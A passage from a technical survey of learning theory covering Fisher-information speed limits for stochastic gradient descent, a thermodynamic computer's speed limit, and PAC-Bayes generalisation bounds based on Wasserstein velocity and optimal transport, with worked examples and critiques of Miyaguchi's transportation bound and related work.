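The distance that weights travel does not tell us how much they have learned about the data. Kobayashi and Dechant (2026), in *Speed limits for information acquisition in stochastic learning dynamics*, bound the rate of learning directly. They suppose that the training data depend on an unknown number z, such as the slope of a line or the frequency of a wave, and measure what the weights reveal about z by the Fisher information

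I_t = E[ (∂_z log q_t(θ))² ]

I_t is large when a small change in z shifts the distribution of trained weights a lot relative to its spread. No unbiased estimate of z from the weights can have a variance below 1/I_t.

Their bound applies to stochastic gradient descent with Gaussian batch noise. Let u be the average update direction and B the covariance of the batch gradient. Then

rise in I_t per step ≤ E[(∂_z u)ᵀ B⁻¹ (∂_z u)] + ½ E[‖B^{−½} (∂_z B) B^{−½}‖²]

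with the Frobenius norm in the last term. The first term covers information carried by the average update. It is small in directions where the noise is strong. The second covers information carried by the noise itself, whose size and shape may depend on z. The proof counts the information in a single transition from the old weights to the new ones. The new weights cannot contain more than the old weights plus this amount, and they may contain less, because a step can also overwrite information.

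In the simplest test, the data follow y = zx plus noise, where x has variance 1 and the noise has standard deviation 0.5. The model learns the slope z from batches of 100 examples. Near convergence, the bound is 100/0.5² = 400 per step. This equals the Fisher information about z in 100 fresh examples, so a model training at the bound extracts all the information about z in each batch. Multiplying the loss by a constant leaves the bound unchanged, because u² and B scale by the same factor.

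The flow of information reached this maximum at a training time of 4.04, about 404 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. By then the Wasserstein velocity had fallen to less than 2% of its initial value. The weights move quickly at the start, but their initial spread hides the small differences that a change in z would make. Later the spread is narrow enough to reveal those differences, even though the weights hardly move. So a model may still be learning about its data when its Wasserstein velocity is low.

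With several modes, the information in each one arrives fastest at the time

(1/λ) log(1 + √(initial variance / final variance))

When the model can represent the target accurately, modes with larger eigenvalues come earlier. Kobayashi and Dechant tested this by fitting bell-shaped basis functions to a sine wave with unknown amplitude, frequency and phase. Each mode nearly reached its own bound, but at a different time, so the total flow stayed well below the sum of the bounds.

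The evidence is still limited to models that are linear in their weights. Most of the curves come from the Gaussian approximation rather than simulated training. For the straight line, the results of 5,000 simulated runs approached the approximation as the dataset grew. The method also requires a continuous parameter z that generates the data, which experiments in physics often have but a collection of labelled photographs does not.

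### A speed limit for a thermodynamic computer

A thermodynamic computer is a physical device that calculates with components small enough for thermal noise to move them. Entropy production has its ordinary physical meaning in such a device. Whitelam (2026), in *The thermodynamic freedom of a thermodynamic computer*, simulated one with 74 fluctuating units that classifies handwritten digits with about 97% accuracy. The distribution is over the device's states while it classifies an image, rather than over learned parameters, so the speed limit bounds classification time and does not apply to training.

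Whitelam used the Gaussian formula to get a lower bound on W₂ and combined it with an upper bound on entropy production. Together these give a lower bound on the efficiency, defined as the minimum run time divided by the actual run time. When the device's couplings switched on gradually, the bound reached 0.61. Scaling up the device's energy function and adding noise to match made it run up to eight times as fast at the same accuracy and efficiency. This is the physical counterpart of rescaling the loss, but running the device eight times as fast produces eight times the heat and requires 64 times the power.

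## Bounding generalisation error with the Wasserstein velocity

A trained model usually has a higher loss on new data than on its training data. The difference is the generalisation gap. If the loss changes smoothly with the parameters, nearby predictors have similar gaps. So if we know the gap of one distribution over predictors, we can bound the gap of another by moving the first to the second and adding up the changes along the way. Miyaguchi proved a theorem based on this idea in 2019, using the Wasserstein velocity to measure the movement. The theorem builds on the standard PAC-Bayes bound, which fails for a single predictor.

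### The standard PAC-Bayes bound

Suppose the losses lie between 0 and 1 and the n training examples are independent. The analyst fixes a prior U before seeing them. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, every posterior q then satisfies

average gap over q ≤ √( (KL(q‖U) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) )

*Integral Probability Metrics PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Amit, Moran and colleagues, 2022) gives this form and credits it to David McAllester. The guarantee holds for all posteriors at once, so the analyst can choose q after seeing the data.

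The proof rests on an inequality of Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. For any function X of the predictor,

E_q[X] ≤ KL(q‖U) + ln E_U[e^X]

The last term involves only the prior, which does not depend on the data. We set X to 2(n − 1) times the squared gap. For a fixed predictor, the training loss is an average of n independent terms, so the gap is rarely much larger than 1/√n, and the mean of e^X over training sets is at most n. By Markov's inequality, E_U[e^X] exceeds n/δ with probability at most δ. Dividing by 2(n − 1) and taking the square root gives the bound.

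For example, suppose a model with 1,000 parameters is trained on 60,000 examples, and its trained weights w have length 1. The prior is a Gaussian centred at zero with standard deviation 0.033 in each parameter, and the posterior is a Gaussian centred at w with standard deviation 0.01 in each parameter. The KL divergence is about 1,200, and the bound is 0.10 for δ = 0.05.

This guarantee applies to a predictor that draws fresh weights from q for every input. People rarely deploy such a predictor. *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025) gives the example of breast cancer diagnosis, where a patient needs one consistent answer.

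### Why the bound is infinite for a single predictor

Narrowing the posterior brings it closer to the single predictor w, but each tenfold cut in its standard deviation adds about 2,300 to the KL divergence, or 2.3 per parameter. The bound is 0.17 at a standard deviation of 0.001 and 0.29 at 10⁻⁶. A point mass at w has infinite KL divergence, so its bound is infinite.

Any prior with a density has this problem, because it gives every point a probability of zero. A prior that puts a positive probability p on one predictor gives that predictor a finite KL divergence of ln(1/p). But it can do this for only countably many predictors, and training in a continuous space may not end at one of them. Computers store weights with finite precision, so one could use a uniform prior over all 32-bit values, which gives each weight a KL divergence of 32 ln 2, about 22. But the bound is then below 1 only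 if there are at least 11 training examples per parameter.

If the loss is a convex function of the weights, the loss at the posterior's mean is at most the average loss over the posterior, so a bound on the average loss also holds for the predictor that uses the mean weights. Neural network losses are not convex in the weights, so extending the bound to that predictor also requires working out how much the loss can increase when the mean weights replace weights sampled from the posterior.

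### Posterior flows and their two velocities

Let Δ(f, z) be the expected loss of predictor f on new data minus its loss on the example z. Averaging Δ over the training examples gives the generalisation gap of f.

A posterior flow consists of a starting distribution q_0 and a rule that moves each predictor with a velocity that may depend on its position, the time and some extra randomness. Several predictors can pass through the same point f in different directions, and μ_t(f) is their average velocity there. The time t only marks progress along the path. The flow may be a real training process or one that the analyst invents to connect two distributions.

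Miyaguchi attaches two velocities to a flow. The first is the Wasserstein velocity, written W_t. It is a speed and should not be confused with the distance W₂:

W_t = ( E[‖μ_t(f)‖²] )^½

The average is over q_t. As explained earlier, this is an upper bound on the metric derivative of q_t, and the two are equal when μ_t is the minimum-norm field. The second velocity measures how fast Δ changes as the predictors move:

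V_t = ( E[(μ_t(f)·∇Δ(f, z))²] )^½

Here f comes from q_t, and z is a random training example with probability ½ and a new example otherwise. If the length of ∇Δ is never more than L, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

V_t ≤ L W_t

V_t can be much smaller than this. It is zero, for instance, if the predictors move only along symmetries that leave their outputs unchanged.

For example, let the predictor be a single number f with loss ½(z − f)², where z lies between −1 and 1. The slope of this loss grows with f, so the loss has no finite Lipschitz constant. But ∇Δ is z − E[z], which does not depend on f and has absolute value at most 2. (A footnote in Miyaguchi's paper gives L = 1, which is right if z has mean zero.) If z has a standard deviation of 0.1, V_t is only about 0.1 W_t.

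### The transportation bound

Let D_t be the average gap over q_t. Miyaguchi's Theorem 6 bounds how fast it can grow. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training data,

dD_t/dt ≤ 2V_t √( (KL(q_t‖U) + ln(1/δ) + c(n)) / n ) + 2L W_t/√n

for all posterior flows and all times at once. The term c(n) = ln(e + ln²(2n²)) barely grows, and is about 6.2 for 60,000 examples.

The first term, the chaining term, multiplies the rate at which the loss differences change by the square root of the complexity per example. The second, the transport term, integrates to 2L/√n times the path length. It contains no KL divergence, so it is usually much smaller than the first.

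Integrating both terms along a path bounds the change in the gap from start to end. If the predictors follow the same path twice as fast, V_t and W_t double and the duration halves, so the integral stays the same. The bound therefore doesn't depend on how fast the predictors follow the path, and it gives no reason to expect slower training along the same path to generalise better.

Because D_t is an average over the training examples, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows, without any statistical argument, that D_t never changes faster than √2 V_t. Theorem 6 can improve on this bound only when KL(q_t‖U) + ln(1/δ) + c(n) is less than n/2.

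### Chaining with infinitely small steps

Chaining is an older technique, due to Richard Dudley and Michel Talagrand, for bounding the largest gap in a whole class of predictors. It approximates a predictor f by the nearest point f_0 on a coarse grid, then by f_1 on a finer grid, and so on:

gap(f) = gap(f_0) + [gap(f_1) − gap(f_0)] + [gap(f_2) − gap(f_1)] + …

A finer grid has more points, so a guarantee that holds for all of them is looser. But the steps also get shorter, which makes the differences smaller. If the spacing halves each time, the i-th grid in d dimensions has about 2^{id} points and contributes roughly 2^{−i}√(id/n), and the sum of these contributions is finite.

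Guaranteeing something for N grid points at once is a special case of PAC-Bayes, with a uniform prior over the points and a point mass as posterior, since the KL divergence is then ln N. Miyaguchi replaces the grids with a distribution whose noise shrinks continuously, and the sum with an integral. The proof bounds the growth of the gap at one instant in four steps:

1. By the chain rule, dD_t/dt is the average of μ_t(f)·∇Δ(f, z) over q_t and the training examples.
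2. This expression is linear in the direction of movement. We can therefore replace μ_t(f) with a random direction h, drawn from a Gaussian with mean μ_t(f) and variance a in each coordinate, without changing the average. The prior for the pair (f, h) draws f from U and h from a Gaussian with the same variance but mean zero. The KL divergence for the pair is KL(q_t‖U) + W_t²/(2a), which is finite even though μ_t is a deterministic function.
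3. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality applies to X = h·∇Δ(f, z) after subtracting ½(X² + E[X²]), where the mean is over new data. For any X with mean zero, this correction keeps the mean of the exponential at or below 1, so the proof needs no upper limit on the loss. The correction adds V_t² + aL² to the bound, which is why V_t mixes training data and new data equally.
4. Multiplying the movement by a factor λ and choosing the best λ turns λV_t² + KL/(nλ) into 2V_t√(KL/n). Choosing the best a turns aL² + W_t²/(2an) into √2 L W_t/√n.

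The theorem has a factor of 2 instead of √2 in its last term, and a small term c(n), so that it still holds when λ and a are chosen after seeing the data.

Jean-Yves Audibert and Olivier Bousquet had already combined PAC-Bayes with chaining in 2007. Their chain follows a tree of grid points that starts from one fixed predictor, so it cannot start from a noisy posterior. Miyaguchi adds that the KL divergence between their discretised distributions is hard to evaluate in practice.

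### Shrinking a Gaussian to a point

The simplest flow removes the noise from a Gaussian posterior N(w, s²I) in d dimensions. Let every predictor f move towards w with velocity w − f. After a time t its distance from w has shrunk by a factor of e^t, so q_t is N(w, e^{−2t}s²I) and

W_t = e^{−t} s√d

The field w − f is a gradient, so W_t is exactly the metric derivative. The path has length s√d, which is also the W₂ distance from the starting Gaussian to the point w.

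Relative to the starting Gaussian, the KL divergence is

KL(q_t‖q_0) = d t − (d/2)(1 − e^{−2t})

It grows without limit, by almost d per unit of time. But the theorem multiplies its square root, which grows like √t, by a velocity that falls like e^{−t}, so the integral of the product is finite. Integrating numerically with V_t ≤ L W_t gives about 1.3 L s d/√n for the main part of the bound.

The table uses the earlier example, with d = 1,000, s = 0.01, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, and assumes L = 1. The last column is the integral of both terms of the theorem.

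| t | Standard deviation | W_t | KL(q_t‖q_0) | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.316 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0037 | 0.116 | 568 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.0014 | 0.043 | 1,509 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.000067 | 0.0021 | 4,500 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.00000045 | 0.000014 | 9,500 | 0.057 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | infinite | 0.057 |

These figures use q_0 as the prior. This is valid only if w was chosen without using the data, which is not true of trained weights. With the earlier prior, centred at zero with standard deviation 0.033, the KL divergence starts at about 1,200 instead of 0, and the total rises to 0.12.

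By the Lipschitz condition, removing the noise changes the gap by at most L s√d, which is 0.32 here. Even with q_0 as the prior, the transportation bound of 1.3 L s d/√n is smaller than this only if d is less than about 0.6 n. With 100,000 parameters and the same 60,000 examples, the transportation bound is 5.4 and the Lipschitz bound is 3.2. For a model with more parameters than training examples, the transportation bound is therefore no improvement unless we can show that V_t is well below L W_t.

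### The cost of removing randomness

Minimising the integral of the theorem's right side over all flows from one distribution to another gives what Miyaguchi calls the optimal transportation distance between predictors. It depends on the training data and the prior as well as on the two distributions. Corollary 7 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all q_0 and q satisfy

expected loss of q ≤ training loss of q + distance(q_0, q) + average gap over q_0

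One way to use it is to let q_0 be the prior. The prior does not depend on the data, so its average gap is of order 1/√n however complex the model is, and the distance from the prior bounds the gap of q. The other way is to let q_0 be a noisy posterior and q a point mass. The standard bound then controls the last term, and the distance bounds how much the gap can increase when the noise is removed (derandomisation).

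In the example, the gap of the single predictor w is at most 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22. Starting with less noise makes the standard bound worse, but removing the noise then adds less to the total. With a standard deviation of 0.002, the two parts are 0.15 and 0.03, which gives a total of 0.18.

A cruder method does nearly as well. If we apply the standard bound with a standard deviation of 0.0007 and use only the Lipschitz condition to remove the rest of the noise, the total is 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20. This works because the KL divergence grows only logarithmically as the noise shrinks, so starting with very little noise adds little to the bound.

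Chaining improves the bound much more when the KL divergence grows like 1/s², as it does for wide networks. The crude method's bound is then the sum of a term proportional to s and one proportional to 1/(s√n), so even with the best choice of s it falls only like n^{−1/4}. The transportation bound falls like n^{−1/2}, apart from a logarithmic factor.

### Spectrally normalised networks

Miyaguchi applies the bound to a network with K layers, each with an m × m weight matrix W_k, and an activation function such as ReLU. The network has d = m²K parameters. The spectral norm ‖W_k‖₂ is the largest factor by which a layer can stretch a vector, and the Frobenius norm ‖W_k‖_F is the length of the layer's weights written as one long vector. The bound depends on two quantities:

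- R is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, times the length of the largest input, times the product of the K spectral norms.
- A² is the sum over layers of ‖W_k‖_F²/‖W_k‖₂². Each ratio is close to 1 if one direction dominates the layer and equals m if the layer stretches all directions equally.

The paper writes A as |w|/L̄, where |w| is the length of the vector of all the weights and L̄ is the geometric mean of the layers' spectral norms. But the proof first rescales the layers so that their spectral norms are equal, which changes |w| without changing what the network computes. The two formulas agree only after this rescaling.

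The noisy predictor adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρL̄/(√m Kγ) to each weight, where γ = √(2 ln(2em)). The noise raises each layer's spectral norm by a fraction of about ρ/K at most, and therefore the product of all K norms by a factor of at most about e^ρ. Theorem 8 states that for a suitable heavy-tailed prior, removing this noise costs at most

4e^ρ R √(mK²/n) × [ A·I(√m ρ/(Kγ)) + (ρ/(Kγ))(1 + √(c₂/m)) ]

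Here c₂ is a logarithmic term, and I(a) is the integral of √ln(1 + u^{−2}) from 0 to a, which is finite for the same reason as in the Gaussian example.

This result depends on V_t being small. Random noise of size σ in each entry of an m × m matrix has a Frobenius norm of about σm, and W_t depends on that norm. V_t depends on the layer's output, which the same noise changes by only about σ√m for an input of length 1. The proof's bound on V_t is therefore √m times smaller than its bound on W_t.

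Combining Theorem 8 at ρ = 1 with a standard PAC-Bayes bound gives Corollary 9. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and m is large, then with high probability the gap of every deterministic network of this kind is at most of order

R A √(mK²/n)

apart from logarithmic factors. The noisy part of the calculation has no factor R, so this form assumes that R is at least about 1.

Behnam Neyshabur, Srinadh Bhojanapalli, David McAllester and Nathan Srebro had obtained the same rate in 2018 by a different method. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) explain in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* that this method counts an answer as correct only if the right class outscores the others by a margin. It then restricts the noise to weight changes that alter the outputs by less than a quarter of the margin, so removing the noise cannot turn a safely correct answer into a wrong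 one. Miyaguchi replaces the margin with the assumption that the loss is Lipschitz in the outputs, and concludes that neither the noise nor the margin is necessary for this rate. A 2017 bound by Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky is slightly tighter.

The bound on classification error still depends on the margin. Classification error jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so it isn't Lipschitz. To bound it with Corollary 9, we can use a loss that falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the winning margin grows from 0 to some chosen value. The slope of that loss, and hence R, is inversely proportional to that value. The two rates that agree are also only upper bounds, so their agreement does not show that noise has no effect on how well real networks generalise.

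Bounds based on the VC dimension, a measure of how many labellings a class of networks can produce, are of order √(dK/n) = mK/√n and do not depend on the trained weights. The bound in Corollary 9 is RA/√m times as large. If every layer stretches all directions equally, A is √(mK), so this ratio is R√K and the new bound is larger than the VC bound whenever R√K is more than 1.

Consider a network with m = 1,000, K = 5, R = 1 and 60,000 training examples. The table omits constants and logarithms.

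| Ratio ‖W_k‖_F²/‖W_k‖₂² in each layer | Corollary 9 | VC bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 | 20 |
| 1,000 (the worst case) | 46 | 20 |

Since the loss is never more than 1, none of these values constrains the actual gap. With its constants included, Theorem 8's term for removing the noise is about 89 in the first row when ρ = 1. R = 1 is also a favourable assumption, since ten layers, each with a spectral norm of 2, would multiply R by 1,024.

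### Weak points of the argument

The paper contains no experiments, so it has no measured example of the transportation bound giving a useful number for a real network. Several parts of the argument make such a number hard to get.

V_t involves an average over new data, which the analyst does not have. The fallback L W_t is computable, but in high dimensions it loses the advantage that made the network result work. The analyst could estimate V_t from held-out examples, but it would be simpler to estimate the gap directly from the same examples. A theoretical bound on V_t, like the one for spectrally normalised networks, requires a new analysis for each architecture.

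The Lipschitz condition is also a problem, since most deep networks have no single constant L that holds for all parameter values. Miyaguchi makes the theorem applicable by letting the measure of length vary with the parameters, but the product of the layers' spectral norms then reappears in the factor R.

Nobody knows how to find the best flow in general, but any flow gives a valid upper bound, and the linear contraction is enough for all the results in the paper. The theorem also holds for every field that generates a given path of distributions, so we can minimise W_t by replacing a field that circulates mass with the minimum-norm field. This may not minimise V_t, which measures movement differently.

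Corollary 9 is also limited because it covers all networks of the given form at once. This makes it a uniform convergence bound, and Amit and colleagues describe the known bounds of this kind as extremely loose for deep networks. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) proves that deterministic PAC-Bayes bounds of the kind Neyshabur and colleagues use cannot be smaller than the best uniform convergence bound for the predictors that the training algorithm produces. Removing the noise in this way therefore cannot give a useful bound where uniform convergence fails to.

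### Applying the bound to a training run

Miyaguchi suggests that the theorem could help analyse stochastic gradient descent, because its bound depends on how the search reached a predictor as well as on the predictor itself. For full-batch gradient descent with small steps, most of what the theorem requires is available. The initialisation distribution can serve as both q_0 and the prior, because the programmer chooses it before seeing the data. W_t is the root mean square gradient over runs.

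In the running example, suppose each training example is a number z within 1 of its true mean, the loss is (w − z)², and the 10,000 training examples average 3. A standard Gaussian start gives W_t = √40 e^{−2t}. Here ∇Δ = 2(z − E[z]), so L = 2. For δ = 0.05, the theorem shows that training increases the average gap by at most 0.55, however long it lasts. The exact increase is 6 times the difference between the training average of z and its true mean, and this increase rarely exceeds 0.12. The bound is therefore several times too large, but it stays finite even when every run converges to the same point, while the KL divergence from the start grows like 2t.

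For a network, the KL divergence looks harder to compute, but Clerico, Farghly and colleagues (2022), in *Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes*, give a formula that helps. They follow the density along a single run of gradient descent on L(θ). By the continuity equation, its logarithm grows at the rate ∇·∇L(θ_t), the sum of the second derivatives of the training loss. Their own bound on the gap of the final predictor therefore depends on

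log( q_0(θ_0)/q_0(θ_T) ) + ∫_0^T ∇·∇L(θ_t) dt

where q_0 is the density of the initialisation. The bound holds with high probability over both the data and the random start, and it requires no noise in the predictor. It uses no Wasserstein velocity, and it diverges for long training because the density piles up at the minima. In the running example, the integral is 2T.

Averaged over starting points, this expression equals KL(q_T‖q_0), the quantity used in Theorem 6. An experimenter could therefore estimate the theorem's right-hand side from gradients and second derivatives along several runs, with L W_t in place of V_t. The result would be tighter than the trivial bound only while the KL divergence stays below about half the number of training examples. For a single run from a known start, the KL divergence is infinite from the beginning, so the theorem gives no useful bound.

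With random batches, the root mean square speed of the runs still gives an upper bound on W_t, but the KL divergence is again hard to estimate.

As of December 2026, no published work seems to apply the theorem to the path of stochastic gradient descent. Miyaguchi (2020) considered how to estimate the distance in *A Study on Estimation of PAC-Bayesian Transportation Distance*. Later papers cite the bound mainly as a method for removing noise, and Clerico and colleagues group it with methods that rely on specific architectural assumptions. Most work that combines PAC-Bayes with optimal transport instead replaces the KL divergence with a distance between prior and posterior, as Amit and colleagues do.

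Leblanc and Germain's recent work on single predictors also avoids following a path. They compare the noisy predictors' error rate a on examples that a chosen predictor gets right with their error rate b on examples that it gets wrong. If the noisy predictors' overall error rate is r, the chosen predictor's error rate is exactly (r − a)/(b − a). For a weighted majority vote, b is at least ½ and a is at least 0, so the vote's error rate is at most 2r. Better estimates of a and b give tighter bounds. In their experiments, the bounds were up to twice as tight as those from earlier methods, though they sometimes came with a less accurate classifier.

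Lemire Paquin and colleagues bound the generalisation gap of the difference between the loss at the posterior's mean and the average loss over the posterior. Their bound uses the first and second derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, and it requires a smooth network and a smooth loss. When they penalised these derivatives while training an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 4,096 images, test accuracy rose from 78.8% to between 81.2% and 81.7%, depending on the settings. The penalty helped only in suitable coordinates, and accuracy did not improve meaningfully when they computed the derivatives with respect to the raw weights, whose scale the network's normalisation layers partly cancel.

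## Bounding generalisation error with the distance between distributions

The transportation bound uses a velocity and a KL divergence at every point along a path of predictors. Other bounds use only the distance between two distributions, such as a prior and a posterior, the results of training on two datasets that differ in one example, or the initial and final distributions of a training process.

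Most of these bounds use the 1-Wasserstein distance W₁, the smallest mean displacement over all couplings. The mean of a set of lengths is at most their root mean square, so W₁ ≤ W₂. A bound that increases with W₁ therefore stays valid if we replace W₁ with W₂.

### A prior, a posterior and a Lipschitz loss

Suppose the loss on every example changes by at most G per unit of distance between predictors. The gap is a difference of two average losses, so it changes by at most 2G per unit. If we pair predictors from the posterior q with predictors from the prior U, using the best coupling, we get

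average gap over q ≤ average gap over U + 2G W₁(q, U)

As before, the average gap over the prior is of order 1/√n. The bound contains no KL divergence, and both distributions can be point masses.

Viallard, Haddouche and colleagues (2023), in *Learning via Wasserstein-Based High Probability Generalisation Bounds*, develop this idea. They split the n training examples into K parts and give each part its own prior U_i, which may depend on all the examples outside that part. Suppose the parts are equal in size, the loss is non-negative, and its mean square under each prior is at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior then satisfies

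average gap over q ≤ (2G/K) Σ_i W₁(q, U_i) + √(2K ln(K/δ)/n)

The bound allows the loss to be unbounded. Its distance term has no factor that shrinks as the number of examples n grows, so the term falls only if the priors get closer to the posterior. Splitting the data into more parts lets each prior be learned from more of the data, but it increases the last term. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, that last term is 0.01 for one part, 0.11 for 49 parts and 0.26 for 245 parts.

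In the experiments, the priors and the posterior are point masses, so each W₁ is the distance between two weight vectors. Viallard and colleagues first train K networks, each without one part of the data. They then train a final network with a penalty on its average distance from those K. By their count, networks trained this way had a lower test error than ordinarily trained networks on 9 of 13 datasets.

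On MNIST, the better of two penalty strengths reduced the test error from 12.7% to 9.4%. The training error also fell, from 11.9% to 8.4%, so the gap between the two grew from 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points. The test error fell because the networks fit the training data better, not because they generalised better. The penalty was also much weaker than the theorem requires, with a factor of 1/n or 1/√n in place of 2G. The main results are error rates, not values of the bound, so they do not show whether the bound is non-vacuous for these networks.

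A second theorem in the paper covers online learning, where examples arrive one at a time and the learner updates its predictor after each. If each prior is the previous predictor, the distance term is 2G times the average distance between successive predictors. The bound is then useful only if the sum of these distances grows more slowly than the number of examples.

### Making the distance term shrink with more data

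The factor 2G is larger than necessary because it doesn't account for averaging over training examples. If two predictors have different losses on many examples, most of the random error in the average difference cancels out. Amit and colleagues used this cancellation to get explicit rates for finite sets of predictors and for linear regression. *Wasserstein PAC-Bayes Learning* (Haddouche and Guedj, 2023) extends the method to any bounded region of a d-dimensional parameter space.

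They cover the region with a fine grid and apply a concentration inequality to every pair of grid points. With high probability, the gap then changes by only about G√(d/n) per unit of distance, apart from logarithms and a small error at distances below the grid spacing. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n larger than d, the resulting bound is of order

√( G(G + 1) d (1 + W₁(q, U)) / n )

again apart from logarithms. It also holds for Gaussian priors and posteriors with bounded means and variances, because cutting off their tails changes little. The number of parameters appears explicitly, whereas in the standard bound it matters only through the KL divergence.

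### Bures–Wasserstein gradient descent

Haddouche and Guedj also connect their bound to a training method by Lambert and colleagues. Its target is the Gibbs posterior, a density proportional to the prior times e^{−c × training loss} for some constant c. Let V be the negative log of this density. The method looks for the Gaussian with the smallest KL divergence from the target. At each step, it draws a point X from the current Gaussian and updates the mean m and covariance Σ:

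m → m − η∇V(X)

Σ → MΣM, where M = I − η(∇²V(X) − Σ⁻¹)

It then limits the length of m and the eigenvalues of Σ. Apart from these limits, the algorithm is stochastic gradient descent over Gaussians, with movement measured by W₂. In one dimension, if V has constant curvature a, the standard deviation σ changes by η(1/σ − aσ) per step, which is a small step of the earlier equation for Langevin dynamics at temperature 1. The algorithm stores the Gaussian itself, whereas Langevin dynamics represents the distribution with many runs.

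If the curvature of V lies between α and 1 in every direction and the step size is small enough, the expected squared W₂ distance from the best Gaussian after k steps is at most

e^{−αkη} W₂(start, best)² + 36dη/α²

The first term describes how the influence of the starting point shrinks as the method runs. The second comes from the random draws of X. With d = 10, α = ½ and an initial squared distance of 5, guaranteeing an expected squared distance of 0.01 takes about 4 million steps if the two terms contribute equally.

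Haddouche and Guedj combine this result with a PAC-Bayes bound that uses the Gibbs posterior as its prior. Because this prior depends on the data, they use differential privacy, which limits how much one example can change a distribution. After enough steps, the bound on the gap no longer depends on where training started, but it still depends on the distance between the best Gaussian and the Gibbs posterior.

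The result assumes a convex, smooth and Lipschitz loss, which excludes neural networks, as Haddouche and Guedj point out. The final form of their bound also requires d ln d < ln n, so n must exceed d^d, which means more than ten billion examples for a model with ten parameters.

### General transport costs

Beck, Ochs and Fadili (2026), in *Optimal Transport PAC-Bayes Bounds*, allow any non-negative cost c(f, f′) for moving mass from predictor f to predictor f′. Let T(q, U) be the smallest mean cost over all couplings. Their regularity condition is that, for almost every training set,

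gap(f)² − gap(f′)² ≤ C_n c(f, f′) for all f and f′

Their Theorem 2.2 states that if the loss lies between 0 and 1 and this condition holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ every posterior satisfies

average gap over q ≤ √( C_n T(q, U) + ln(n/δ)/(2(n − 1)) )

With C_n = 1/(2(n − 1)), this is the standard PAC-Bayes bound with T in place of the KL divergence.

Averaging the condition over the optimal coupling of q and U shows that the mean squared gap under q is at most the mean squared gap under U plus C_n T(q, U). Because the prior U does not depend on the data, the argument behind the standard bound shows that the mean squared gap under U is at most the last term under the root. The theorem follows because the square of the average gap is at most the average squared gap.

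How useful the theorem is depends on how fast C_n falls.

| Setting | C_n | Distance term in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, W₁ | 1/n | n^(−1/2) |
| Classifiers with finite VC dimension, total variation | 1/n | n^(−1/2) |
| Loss differences of at most G × distance^p, W_p^p | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/4) |

W_p^p is the smallest mean of the pth power of the distance, so it equals W₁ when p = 1 and W₂² when p = 2. The result in the third row also requires a limit on the complexity of the set of loss differences. The linear regression result extends to any cost that is an increasing concave function of distance, such as the square root of distance.

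The last row has a slower rate because of how the proof treats the squared gaps. The difference between two squared gaps equals the difference between the gaps times their sum. For linear regression, both factors are of order n^(−1/2). For the last row, Beck and colleagues use only the fact that each gap is at most 1, so their bound on the sum does not shrink as n grows. They also leave out a factor of 2, since the sum of two gaps can be as large as 2.

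The linear regression bound does not depend on the number of weights. If the inputs, labels and weight vectors have length at most 1, we can divide the squared error by 4 to keep it at most 1. The bound is then about 0.04 for 60,000 examples and W₁ = 1.

For a general Lipschitz loss, the bounds are much weaker. In the earlier example with 1,000 parameters and 60,000 training examples, the W₁ distance between the Gaussian prior and posterior is about 1.24. With G = ½, the bound of Viallard and colleagues with one prior is 1.25. For the same Gaussians, cut off at a distance of 2 from the origin, the bound of Haddouche and Guedj is about 1.7 and that of Beck and colleagues is about 0.80. The standard bound with the KL divergence is 0.10.

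For a point-mass posterior, the standard bound is infinite, while the bound of Beck and colleagues is 0.86. But the standard bound exceeds 0.86 only when the posterior's standard deviation is below about 10⁻⁴⁰.

### Why the squared distance fails on a continuous space

When p = 2, the cost is squared distance, and on a continuous parameter space the regularity condition can hold only if the squared gap is the same for every predictor. Suppose two predictors are a distance r apart, and divide the line between them into N equal steps. The condition limits the change in the squared gap to C_n(r/N)² per step, or C_n r²/N in total. This limit goes to zero as N grows, so the squared gap must be the same at both ends.

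The same argument works wherever a curve of finite length joins any two predictors. Under the assumption in the last row of the table, it implies that all predictors have the same loss on any given example, so learning cannot reduce the loss.

Beck and colleagues state their theorem for every p ≥ 1 on a compact space and assume that the loss satisfies the condition. They test W₂ only on a finite grid of linear predictors with two weights, where this assumption can hold. If neighbouring grid points are s apart, the distance r between any two different predictors is at least s, so r ≤ r²/s. A loss with Lipschitz constant G therefore satisfies the squared condition with constant G/s, which doubles when the spacing halves.

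Even on a square grid, squaring the distance gains little, because C_n W₁ is at most √2 times the corresponding term for the squared distance. The proof moves between grid points one neighbour at a time.

We can repair the condition on a continuous space by adding a constant to the cost. If the ordinary distance r satisfies the condition with constant C, then so does the larger cost

ε + C²r²/(4ε)

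for any ε > 0, with C_n = 1. The best choice, ε = ½C W₂, gives a distance term of C W₂. But this is what we get by replacing W₁ with W₂ in the ordinary bound, so the squared distance brings no improvement.

Two earlier generalisation bounds involve W₂. Miyaguchi's 2019 transportation bound uses a root mean square velocity, the velocity associated with W₂, and Haddouche and Guedj's bound for Bures–Wasserstein gradient descent contains a W₂ distance. Beck and colleagues' claim that W₁ is the only optimal transport distance previously used for provable generalisation guarantees is therefore too broad. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that neither bound puts a power of W₂ directly in place of the KL divergence. Miyaguchi's bound keeps the KL divergence and follows a path, while Haddouche and Guedj use W₂ only as an upper bound on W₁.

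### Experiments with transport costs

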